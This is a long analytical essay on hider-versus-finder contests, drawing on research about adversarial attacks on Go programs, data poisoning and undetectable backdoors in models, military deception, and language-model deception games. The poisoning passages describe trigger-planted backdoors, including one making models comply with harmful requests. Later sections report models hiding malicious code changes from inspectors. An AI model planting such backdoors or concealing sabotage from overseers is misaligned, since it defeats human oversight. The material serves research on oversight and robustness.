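The best programs for the board game Go play far better than any human, but they can still have weaknesses that are easy to exploit. In 2023 a team led by Tony Wang trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The adversary plays poorly by normal standards. It lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo did not learn to recognize this danger, although amateur players can easily do so.

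In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined three ways to fix this. In the first, KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original adversary, but when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, its win rate rose to 92%. The further training used only 8% as much computing power as the defence. Another adversary won 91% of games with an unrelated trick, although the trick worked less well when KataGo searched for longer before each move.

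The second defence was a simulated arms race. In each of nine rounds, the program learned to beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary learned to beat the improved program. A new adversary from outside these rounds still won 81% of games against the final program, though it was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program. For the third defence, the researchers replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer. The ring attack still worked, so they suspect that the weakness comes from learning by self-play.

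More thinking time helped KataGo, but one adversary still won 56% of games against a May 2024 version that examined 65,536 positions per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. These results show that a system can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that people wouldn't, but not that a superintelligence would have the same problem. Unlike a superintelligence, KataGo can't read a description of the ring attack or notice that it keeps losing in the same way.

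### Which side moves last

In the simulated arms race, the program and the adversary could each usually beat earlier versions of the other, so the result depended heavily on which had trained more recently.

A small game shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the finder can use detector A or detector B, and the hider can use a pattern designed against either. Each detector catches 10% of the launchers carrying the pattern designed against it and 90% of the others. If the hider knows which detector the finder will use, the finder catches 10%. If the finder chooses after seeing the pattern, it catches 90%. If both sides choose at the same time, each side's best strategy is to toss a coin, and the finder catches 50% on average.

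Here the finder benefits from being unpredictable. If it chooses at random among ten detectors with completely different weaknesses, the hider guesses right one time in ten and the finder catches 82% of the launchers. Greater intelligence can't improve the hider's guess because the choice is random, just as it can't help a finder guess which shelter a launcher is in.

In practice, detectors tend to share weaknesses. The pattern Lou and colleagues designed against YOLOv3 also worked on several other detectors, all trained on the same public photographs. The finder would get more varied detectors by training them on different data, including pictures the hider has never seen. It could also run all ten detectors and raise the alarm if any reacts. But if each one has an independent false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate is almost 10%.

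To move last, the hider has to know how the finder's detector behaves. Tseng and colleagues let their adversaries play against a frozen copy of the program and look up its evaluation of any position. Woo and Lee gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector. A military hider can't normally send test pictures to its rival's detector and see the results. It might steal a copy, or recover one from a drone that crashed on its territory. Otherwise it has to design its pattern using its own detectors and hope the rival's detector shares their weaknesses.

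The finder has an advantage in timing because it can update its software faster than the hider can repaint its launchers. It can retrain its detector after the launchers have been painted and run the new version on old pictures, just as it can reanalyse old sonar recordings. A strange pattern can even make a launcher easier to find, since a finder that learns about the pattern can search for it.

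However, a finder that misses a launcher usually doesn't know it. KataGo's developer could see every lost game and add it to the training data. A finder without such feedback has to imagine the hider's patterns and train against those, and greater intelligence should help a lot with that. When both sides are equally capable, the result will depend partly on whether the hider can get a copy of the detector and how often the finder replaces it.

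### Planting a weakness in the training data

The hider can also create a weakness in the finder's model by slipping altered examples into its training data, which is called data poisoning. The aim is often to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger.

A hider could poison the finder's training data by painting a red square on the roofs of several hundred ordinary lorries. The finder's analysts would correctly label these vehicles as lorries, and the detector might learn that a red square means a lorry. The hider could then paint red squares on its launchers so that the detector mistakes them for lorries. Staged sightings of fake launchers make a detector worse in general, but this poisoning could leave its performance on unmarked vehicles intact, so the finder would have little reason to suspect anything.

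A more capable finder will probably train on more data, which might dilute the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model produces gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input.

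The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the data made almost no difference.

The number of poisoned examples also largely determined success when the researchers planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They got a similar result in fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions, with a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. However, when they continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the trigger gradually became less effective.

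If image detectors behave the same way, a finder can't protect itself just by training a larger model on more pictures, because the hider would need to control only a few hundred of those pictures, however many the finder used. But these experiments used text and fairly simple behaviours, and the largest model was small by current standards. A capable finder would also inspect its data for suspicious patterns, such as an unusual number of lorries with red squares.

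### Recognising a trigger

Suppose the finder suspects that someone has tampered with its detector. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a backdoor can be impossible to detect by examining the model alone, even with full access to it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore studied an easier task, in which the defender also has a particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They define a game with four steps:

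1. The attacker chooses a function f, which gives a yes or no answer to every input, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

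In the launcher example, f is the detector without the backdoor, f* is the detector with it, and the trigger is a picture of a launcher with a red square.

If computing power is unlimited, the defender's success depends on how complex the functions are, as measured by their VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "answer yes if the temperature is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer for a single temperature but can never give yes for a lower temperature and no for a higher one.

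Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of error is within a constant factor of the VC dimension multiplied by ε, the fraction of answers the backdoor changes, up to a maximum of one half. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the chance of error is on the order of 0.1%. If it changes one answer in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing.

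The defender uses the suspect function's outputs on random inputs to predict what an honest function would output on the suspicious input. The backdoor affects so few inputs that a modest random sample will probably include none of them. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output.

A larger and more flexible detector usually has a higher VC dimension, so in the worst case the finder can rule out only backdoors that are triggered more rarely. Making a detector more powerful can therefore make it harder to defend, even for a finder with unlimited computing power.

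The result is very different when the defender has to work in polynomial time. If one-way functions exist and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator can be built, there are backdoors that no such defender can recognise much better than by guessing. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles a program without changing what it does, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it started from. In 2021 cryptographers showed how to build one under well-studied assumptions.

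To prove this, Christiano and colleagues start with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker flips the answer for the trigger, removes the part of the key that would reveal the original answer, and scrambles the program. The defender can read the whole program, but the flipped answer looks as random as the correct one would.

More computing power on both sides favours the hider. Suppose the fastest way to see through the scrambling takes 2^n steps, where n is the length of the key in bits. A finder whose computers become a thousand times faster gains nothing if the hider adds ten bits to the key, which requires only slightly more computation from the hider. As with guessing the seed of a pseudorandom generator, more intelligence would help the finder only if it led to a fundamentally faster method.

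The theorem has limited relevance to today's detectors, though. It shows that some undetectable backdoors exist, but Christiano and colleagues think their construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training. Known obfuscators are also far too slow to use on large neural networks. For simpler models, defence can take very little computation. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and when all inputs are equally likely, the defender can recognise a trigger by checking whether the input leads to an unusually long series.

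The positive results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy, and a real hider can choose any mark it likes. However, the finder may know how its detector was made, and in the proof, a defender with the original key could easily recognise the trigger.

A finder can therefore protect itself against a tampered program by training its own detector and keeping a full record of the process. Protecting the training data is harder, because the finder has to learn from pictures of its rival's vehicles, and the rival decides how to paint them and where to park them.

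## Deception aimed at the finder's reasoning

A hider can also try to influence what the finder concludes from its evidence. In 1944 the Allies were preparing to invade German-occupied France, and the natural places to land were Calais and Normandy. The Allies chose Normandy and tried to convince the Germans that they would land at Calais. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) describes this operation, called Fortitude. The Allies invented an army group under General George Patton, with plywood aircraft, inflatable tanks and plenty of coded radio traffic for the Germans to intercept. Nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the Normandy landings began.

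The German commanders were human. To judge whether such a plan could work on a much better reasoner, it helps to start with two opponents who reason perfectly.

### Lies between rational opponents

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, treats D-Day as a zero-sum game. The Allies first send a message that costs them nothing, either "Calais" or "Normandy". They then attack one of the two places while the Germans defend one. An attack on undefended Normandy gains 1, and an attack on undefended Calais gains more, because Calais was easier to attack. With a gain of 1.4 for Calais, a value that Crawford uses as an example, the Allies' gains are:

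| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 1.4 | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

Without the message, the Allies do best by attacking Calais 42% of the time (1/2.4), and the Germans do best by defending Normandy 42% of the time. The Allies then gain 0.58 on average.

The message makes no difference if both sides are fully rational. If the word "Calais" made the Germans more likely to defend Calais, the Allies would send it whenever they planned to attack Normandy. The Germans would realise this and do the opposite, the Allies would realise that, and so on. In the only stable outcome, the message has no connection with the plan and the Germans ignore it, so the average gain stays at 0.58.

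Lying becomes useful again when some players are not fully rational. In Crawford's model, some Germans believe whatever they hear and others always assume the reverse. Some Allied commanders habitually tell the truth and others habitually lie, and both kinds attack Calais. The remaining players on each side are sophisticated, meaning they work out the best reply to this mixture. Nobody knows which type of opponent they face.

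Suppose 45% of German commanders believe the Allied announcement, 15% assume the reverse, and 40% are sophisticated. On the Allied side, 60% are liars, 20% are truth-tellers, and 20% are sophisticated. A sophisticated Allied commander should announce Calais and attack Normandy. The believers and the sophisticated Germans will all defend Calais, so the average gain is (0.45 + 0.40) × 1 = 0.85. Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais would fool only the believers, for an average gain of 0.45 × 1.4 = 0.63.

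The sophisticated Germans know all this and still defend Calais. When they hear "Calais", they are equally likely to be facing a truth-teller who will attack Calais or a sophisticated commander who will attack Normandy. Leaving Calais open would hurt them more than leaving Normandy open, so they defend Calais. They can't tell which opponent they face, but none of their beliefs are false.

With these ratios of believers to doubters and of liars to truth-tellers, the feint at Calais remains the best plan as long as believers make up less than 58% of the Germans and sophisticated commanders make up less than 26% of the Allies. With more believers, the Allies should announce Normandy and attack Calais. But when both sides have enough sophisticated players, every type of player gets the same average result as in the game without messages. So if both sides become more rational, lies that take no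 resources to tell lose their value.

### What a finder with a correct model can expect

A Bayesian starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and uses the rules of probability to revise it into a posterior when new evidence arrives. A Bayesian with a correct model won't be misled on average, even by an opponent who lies.

For example, a launcher is equally likely to be in the north or the south valley, and an informer names one of them. The finder knows that 30% of its informers secretly work for the hider and always name the wrong valley, while the rest tell the truth. If the informer names the north, the finder's probability for the north rises to 70%. If he names the south, it falls to 30%. The two reports are equally likely, so the average posterior is 50%, the same as the prior. This is true of any evidence E and hypothesis H, because

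Σ P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H)

where the sum covers every report the finder might receive. When the launcher really is in the north, the finder's probability for the north averages 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. The informer sometimes misleads the finder, but on average he moves it closer to the truth.

If the hider has recruited 60% of the informers and the finder still thinks the figure is 30%, the finder's probability for the true valley averages only 46%, so it would be better off without informers. A finder that knew the true figure would treat each report as evidence that the opposite is true, and its probability for the true valley would average 52%. Against such a finder, the hider does best by recruiting exactly half the informers, which makes their reports worthless.

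Perfect reasoning protects the finder against false beliefs on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the finder will learn anything. A hider can still gain by making the evidence uninformative or by exploiting a mistake in the finder's model.

### Feints that cost something

Ships that threaten Calais can't land troops in Normandy, so a real feint has a cost. Hendricks and McAfee model an attacker who divides its forces between two places, and a defender who gets an imperfect sign of which place is receiving more. The defender then divides an equal force between the same two places. In the simplest case only one place matters, and the attacker's advantage is its share of force there minus the defender's share. The advantage depends on the defender's sensor in a surprising way:

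| What the sensor does | What the attacker does | What the defender does | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to either place almost at random | Sends nearly everything to the real target | Splits its force evenly | 1/2 |
| Points to each place with a chance equal to the share of force there | Can choose among many equally good splits | Sends everything where the sensor points | 0 |
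| Almost always points to the larger force | Sends either everything or just under half to the real target, at random | Sends three-quarters where the sensor points | 1/4 |

Going from the first sensor to the second removes the attacker's advantage, but going to the third restores half of it. A sensor that reliably points to the larger force is easy to fool, because the attacker needs to send only slightly more than half its force to the wrong place. It can then attack the real target with almost half its force against a quarter of the defender's, an advantage of 1/4. It has the same advantage in an all-out attack, with its whole force against three-quarters of the defender's.

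However, this sensor has only two possible readings. A finder that could also see the size of each force would easily distinguish a 51–49 split from an all-out attack. In a zero-sum game, adding a sensor can't leave a rational finder worse off, because it can ignore the new one. The defender in the table does worse because the third sensor replaces the second.

In Operation Fortitude, the Allies kept up the feint even after the invasion began. They dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy.

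### When the hider controls only part of the evidence

*Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) studies a game small enough to solve completely. A hider protects two bases with three air-defence units. A finder wants to attack the weaker base but doesn't know which one it is. The finder's loss is 0 if it meets no units, 1 if it meets three, and between 0 and 1 if it meets one or two.

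Let the loss be 0.5 for one unit and 0.8 for two. Without any information, the finder can only toss a coin. The hider does best by putting two units at one base and one at the other, choosing the stronger base with another coin toss. The finder then loses 0.65 on average, compared with 0.5 if the hider put all three units at one base.

The hider might reveal some of its units to try to steer the attack. If the finder can see only what the hider chooses to reveal, this has no effect, because a rational finder ignores the disclosure and its loss stays at 0.65.

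The finder now has a sensor that detects each concealed unit 30% of the time and each exposed unit 80% of the time. If the hider conceals everything, the sensor detects something at the stronger base 51% of the time and at the weaker base 30%. When the sensor detects something at just one base, the finder can choose the other, and otherwise it can toss a coin. This sends it to the weaker base about 60% of the time and reduces its average loss to 0.62.

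The hider's best reply is to expose the single unit at the weaker base 42% of the time. The chance of a detection there becomes

0.58 × 30% + 0.42 × 80% = 51%

which matches the stronger base. The readings are now useless, so the finder can do no better than toss a coin, and it loses 0.65 again. The hider can't improve on this either, because a finder that ignores its sensor gives the hider nothing more to exploit. If the hider exposed the unit every time, the finder would simply attack wherever it detected something.

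A better sensor can defeat this trick, which works only while one exposed unit is easier to detect than two concealed ones. If the sensor detected 60% of concealed units, it would detect at least one of two concealed units at a base 84% of the time, compared with 80% for one exposed unit. The hider could then no longer make the bases look equally strong, but the finder's loss would at first fall only from 0.65 to 0.644.

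Lies can also leak evidence. Jeffrey Pawlick, Edward Colbert and Quanyan Zhu studied a signalling game, in which one player knows something and sends another player a message about it. They added a detector that sometimes gives a warning when the sender lies. They found that a deceiver can sometimes benefit when the detector is highly accurate.

For example, suppose 10% of the vehicles at a checkpoint are launchers disguised as lorries, and the finder thinks a vehicle is worth inspecting if the chance that it's a launcher is above 5%. Without a detector, the finder inspects every vehicle and finds every launcher. With a detector that flags 80% of launchers and 5% of lorries, the chance of a launcher is 64% for a flagged vehicle and 2.3% for an unflagged one. The finder now inspects only flagged vehicles, so a fifth of the launchers get through. This helps the hider, but the game isn't zero-sum,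 and the finder is also better off because it avoids most inspections.

### Deception that lasts

A moving hider gives the finder new evidence at every step. *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) models a pursuer who watches an evader move and updates its beliefs about where the evader is going. The evader tries to reach its secret target, avoid the pursuer and keep the effort spent on deception low.

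Deceiving a pursuer can take only a modest detour. Say a ship could be heading for either of two harbours, both 96 kilometres ahead, one 28 kilometres to the left and the other 28 kilometres to the right. Each is 100 kilometres away in a straight line. If the ship sails straight ahead for 75 kilometres before turning towards its harbour, it travels 110 kilometres in all. The extra 10% conceals its destination for about two-thirds of the trip, but the ship eventually has to turn, which reveals the destination to the pursuer.

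In simulations, Huang and Zhu found that Bayesian learning greatly reduces the effect of false beliefs that the evader plants at the start. The pursuer can also disguise how well it can manoeuvre, but it can gain from this only by pretending to be agile when it is clumsy.

The pursuer in this model already knows every target the evader might have, but a real finder's list of possible targets may not include the right one.

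### When the right answer is missing

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved a theorem about Bayesians whose hypotheses are all wrong. As independent readings accumulate, the Bayesian's belief concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, even if it isn't very close. (If several are equally close, the belief may never settle.) The theorem measures closeness by

D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x))

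where p(x) is the real chance of reading x and q(x) is its chance under the hypothesis. D is 0 when the hypothesis gives every reading its real chance, and otherwise it is positive.

Suppose a finder thinks an object is either a launcher, which is warm on 70% of looks, or an unheated decoy, which the sun warms on 20% of looks, and considers the two equally likely. The object is actually a decoy with a heater that makes it warm on half of all looks. D is 0.087 for the launcher hypothesis and 0.223 for the unheated decoy, so the finder's belief will settle on the launcher. After 20 looks, 10 of them warm, the finder gives odds of about 15 to 1 that the object is a launcher. After 100 looks, 50 of them warm, its odds for this false hypothesis have risen to about 800,000 to 1.

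A careful finder could notice that something is wrong. A real launcher would be warm on about 70 of the 100 looks, and the chance of it being warm on 50 or fewer is less than 1 in 10,000. The finder misses this if it only compares its two hypotheses and doesn't check whether either fits well. Even if it notices the poor fit, it can't tell from that what the object is. And with enough data, even a useful model of a complicated world will fail some test.

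The finder would do much better with the heated decoy on its list. If it had given that possibility a prior of 1%, with the rest split equally between the other two, its posterior for the heated decoy would be 99% after the same 100 looks. Even with a prior of one in a million, the heated decoy would become more probable than the launcher after about 150 looks. A finder that can think of a million possibilities therefore needs only moderately more data than one that starts with the right three, provided it can work out what each possibility predicts. This is one of the clearest ways greater intelligence could help a finder.

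An equally intelligent hider can look for possibilities that the finder has missed, and it needs only one. It can also set the heater so that the decoy is warm on 70% of looks, just like a launcher. This can work even if the finder has missed nothing, but the hider has to imitate the launcher perfectly.

### Fog-of-war machines

Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* argues that AI won't let commanders see everything on a battlefield, which military leaders have hoped to do for decades. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. Lin's 2025 review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains Geist's two independent reasons for doubting that AI will make this possible. The finder may not know which data to trust, and even with reliable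 data it may not have enough time to work out what they mean.

Reports of troop movements may be deliberate disinformation, and sensors may be faulty, so the finder needs a theory of which data to ignore or discount. Collecting more data can't fully settle this, because the new data may be unreliable too.

Suppose three informers each tell the finder every day whether a launcher is in the north or south valley, and it is equally likely to be in either. The finder never learns who was right, but it sees that the three pairs of informers agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time. If their errors are independent, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce these figures. But so would accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, which the finder might expect if all three worked for the hider and usually lied. The finder can't tell which explanation is right, however many more reports it collects. It has to assume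 that most of its informers are honest, or check some of their reports in another way.

A finder often has another way to check its sources. It can test its sensors on its own submarines and lorries, and it knows how it built its own satellites. To make a satellite as untrustworthy as the three informers, the hider would have to tamper with it or stage what it photographs. Geist shows that a finder needs assumptions from outside the data, but not that they will all be bad.

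The hider can try to exploit this weakness systematically. Geist and Blumenthal call automated systems that plan deception to make the enemy's knowledge less reliable "fog of war machines". Past deception was often haphazard, and commanders hesitated to spend forces on it, partly because a plan the enemy sees through can be worse than useless. AI might coordinate many small deceptions and test them in advance. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, mentions faked images and radio signals, physical objects designed to fool recognition models, and false information fed to the enemy in real time.

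A fog-of-war machine can confuse the finder without making it believe anything in particular. Geist and Blumenthal reproduce an AI-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. They suggest that a hider could use decoys, fake signals and real equipment to produce sensor data that make as little sense as the picture. According to Insight Turkey, Geist's book describes "engineered multistability", in which the hider arranges evidence so that it supports several reasonable interpretations and the finder can't quickly confirm or reject any.

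Confusion of this kind is more likely than a simple lie to work on a superintelligent finder. In the game with two bases, the finder understood the hider's whole strategy and still learned nothing from its sensor. But a patch of forest full of meaningless signals reveals that someone wants to hide something there, so the hider would have to spread the confusion over a large area, including many places where it has nothing to hide.

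### The limits of computation

Geist's other argument is about combining data from many sensors. Suppose a finder has two pictures of ten identical lorries, taken an hour apart, and wants to know which lorry went where. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the lorries, but a standard algorithm can find the most likely match without trying them all. With three pictures there are about 13 trillion combinations, and if the likelihood of a path depends on all three positions together, finding the best combination is NP-hard. A fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none known, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

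According to Lin, Geist argues that each extra piece of data can increase the computing needed faster than computers can improve. A finder that wants to attack moving launchers also needs its answer before they move again. But extra data can also reduce the work, depending on what it records. If the pictures were sharp enough to show number plates, the finder could match the lorries almost instantly.

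Lin notes that results like these concern the worst case, and that the cases commanders actually face may be much easier. Computers regularly solve some NP-hard engineering problems with more than a million variables. The finder would need good reasons to expect an easy case, and Lin thinks knowledge of the particular battlefield could provide them.

The finder also may not need the best answer. Placing a fixed number of sensors to cover as many hiding places as possible is NP-hard. But a simple method, which adds sensors one at a time wherever each covers the most new places, always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. If the best plan covers 18 hiding places, this one covers at least 12. That may be good enough for a patrol, though not for an attacker who must find every launcher.

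In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating probabilities is NP-hard in a general Bayesian network, a common way to represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. Lin also warns that an approximation can go badly wrong if its simplifying assumptions are false. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that a fog-of-war machine could look for and exploit such flaws. They cite analysts who think the usual methods for combining sensor data are unsound and may misjudge a target's position even when implemented perfectly and given good data.

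To benefit from worst cases, however, a hider has to create them. A cryptographer can easily generate hard problems, but a hider has to create them by moving real lorries on roads. Speed limits, fuel and the road network rule out many possible paths, which makes the finder's calculation easier. Choosing the most confusing movements may also be a hard problem for the hider.

A hider can often get the same protection more simply by mixing up its lorries in a tunnel, as in the earlier example. The data then don't contain the answer, so better algorithms wouldn't help even a superintelligent finder. The complexity argument is therefore most useful to the hider when the data do contain the answer but the finder has little time to extract it.

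### Provoking the hider

The finder can act to produce evidence as well as wait for it. During the Cold War, American aircraft flew close to Soviet borders partly to make Soviet crews switch on their radars, so the Americans could record the signals.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The seeker had a list of strategies the hider might be using, each leading to a different hiding place, and calculated where on the map those strategies would send the hider in different directions. If the hider has eight equally likely routes, watching it in a corridor that all eight share doesn't help identify its route, but watching it at a fork where four turn left and four turn right eliminates half of them. Three forks that each halve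 the remaining routes are enough to identify the one it is taking.

The seeker tried to drive the hider towards these forks. It showed itself so that the hider would flee in the right direction, then moved out of sight. The hider, thinking it was safe, continued towards its hiding place while the seeker watched which way it turned. In a laboratory test with robots, the seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average. It took 39 more steps when it explored at random and 24 more when it tried to get closer whenever it could see the hider. The method was also faster than both alternatives in four simulated environments.

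These hiders were easy to exploit. In the laboratory test, one of the researchers drove the hider along a route from the seeker's list. The hider never changed its strategy during a game, and the simulated hiders always fled in a fixed way when they saw the seeker. A more intelligent hider might recognise the provocation, avoid the forks, or wait until it was sure nobody was watching. If it chose its route at random every time, the seeker could still see where it was going in the current game but would learn nothing useful for the next one.

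Provocation can also expose a mistake in the finder's hypotheses. In the example of the heated decoy, the finder gave odds of 800,000 to 1 that the object was a launcher. Suppose the finder now flies a drone over the object, and a real launcher would drive away nine times in ten. Each time the object stays where it is, the odds that it is a launcher rather than a decoy that can't move fall by a factor of ten. If it stays through six independent flights, the odds are about even.

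The hider can respond by ordering its real launchers to stay still when drones appear. The flights would then reveal nothing, but a launcher that the finder had already located would lose its chance to escape an attack.

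## Experiments in which both sides improve

To measure how p(s, s) changes with s, an experimenter would have to make the hider and the finder more capable together and record how often the finder wins. A few studies come close, either by having the two sides learn by playing each other or by putting increasingly strong AI models into both roles.

### OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), simulated players learned hide-and-seek by playing it hundreds of millions of times. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an area with walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Players could move the boxes and ramps or lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers had to stand still for the first 96 to give the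 hiders time to prepare. At every step after that, the hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite.

All the players used copies of one neural network, so the two sides were about as close to parity as they could be. Nothing in the scoring rewarded them for touching the objects, but they learned to use them anyway:

| Strategy | Side that used it | Games played when it appeared |
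|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a shelter out of locked boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using a ramp to get into the shelter | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away from the shelter | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | Later still |

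The rules and objects largely determined which strategies each side could counter. Locking the ramps worked only because the seekers couldn't unlock them. Baker and colleagues expected this defence to end the contest, but their simulator let a player move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. A seeker standing on a box could therefore hold on to the box and slide across the floor with it. In a simulator without this quirk, the seekers might never have found a way past the defence.

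The hiders also needed enough time to prepare. Their score kept falling even after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often couldn't finish before the seekers started moving. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. A more intelligent hider would have had the same problem, because these hiders already knew what to do but ran out of time.

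The two sides also needed very different amounts of practice to respond to each other. The hiders found an answer to the ramps in about 10 million games, while the seekers needed roughly 270 million more to get past the locked ramps. An experimenter who stopped 300 million games into training would have seen no sign that they ever would. Baker and colleagues think this world probably has no further strategies to discover. If so, extra training would eventually stop changing the result, and the finder's chance of success would settle at a level that depends on the objects and the time limit.

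The game isn't a very good model of concealment, though. A shelter made of boxes blocks the seekers' view but also shows them where the hiders are, which would get a missile launcher destroyed. Both sides also learned from an accurate score at every step after the preparation phase, and a military finder gets no such feedback.

### Games of hidden roles

In other games the hider conceals who it is. *Among Us* is a computer game in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being caught. The crewmates carry out tasks, discuss their suspicions and vote to eject a suspect. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, ran 2,054 games of a text version in which 18 language models took random roles. They gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, one for its results as an impostor and one for its results as a crewmate. An impostor's chance of winning is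 then

1 / (1 + 10^((detection rating − deception rating)/400))

Suppose a model's impostor and crewmate ratings start out equal, and its successor gains 200 points as an impostor but only 50 as a crewmate. The successor's impostors then have a 70% chance of beating its own crewmates, up from 50% for the original model.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were much better impostors than the other models, but only about as good as smaller models when playing crewmates. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the strongest deceivers.

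However, the method may understate the improvement in detection, because a crewmate is one of five and can lose when the other four vote badly, whereas an impostor makes up half of its team. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, and impostors by surviving for 50 steps, so the ratings also reflect skills other than detection and deception.

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) gave every role in a game to the same model, so its results directly measure p(s, s). Three traitors, who know one another, face seven faithful players and eliminate one faithful player each night. When GPT-4o played all the roles, 93% of the traitors survived to the end, compared with 33% for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's faithful players voted for a traitor 10% of the time, while a random guess in the first vote would be right 37.5% of the time.

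Curvo takes this as a sign that deception may improve faster than detection, but he ran only ten games per model and calls the findings preliminary. DeepSeek-V3 was roughly as capable as GPT-4o on general benchmarks, yet its traitors survived no more often than those of the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Something particular to GPT-4o may explain its result better than general capability does.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, found the opposite in a similar game. They plotted models' ratings as deceivers and as detectors against a measure of general capability based on votes on a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. In games of Mafia with one mafioso and five villagers, both ratings rose roughly linearly with capability, but the villagers' rating rose faster. If that continued, the finder's chance of beating an equally capable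 hider would rise as both improved.

In another of their games, one model hid a malicious change in a computer program and another inspected the program for it. Here the hider's rating rose faster than the inspector's, because stronger models were more likely to write a change that worked at all. Their working changes were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models.

Engels and colleagues expect trends like these to level off. In one of their test games, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning strategy is to leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16, and a model that has found it can't improve further. If hiding and finding both have ceilings like this, a steeper slope matters only until both sides reach them.

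### A game with a truthful witness

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, cut Mafia down to little more than one decision. Only three players take part in the discussion. They are a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who knows neither of their roles. They talk for two rounds and then vote. Since the mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, the villager decides the game. The mafioso's chance of winning, p, roughly follows the formula

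ln(p/(1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is how well the mafioso deceives, d is how well the detective gets the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between m and d. If m is 1 lower than d, the mafioso wins 27% of the time when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2. If m is 1 higher than d, those figures become 73% and 88%. A more responsive villager is therefore easier to fool when the mafioso is more convincing than the detective.

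The published results include 100 games for each of five models, with the same model playing every role. If the villager only guessed, the mafioso would win about 50 of each 100 games.

| Model in every role | Mafioso's wins in 100 games |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 35 or 28 (the published counts disagree) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 8 |

The villager did no better than guessing with Mistral 7B, the weakest of these models, but the mafioso usually lost with the others. This is some evidence that detection gains more than deception when both sides are equally capable, but general capability doesn't explain the models' ranking well. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst villager of the ten models Costa and Vicente tested, even though it was one of the more advanced. Rankings also changed with the instructions. When the researchers replaced a prompt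 of about 800 words with one of 12, the correlation between the old and new deception scores was only about 0.5.

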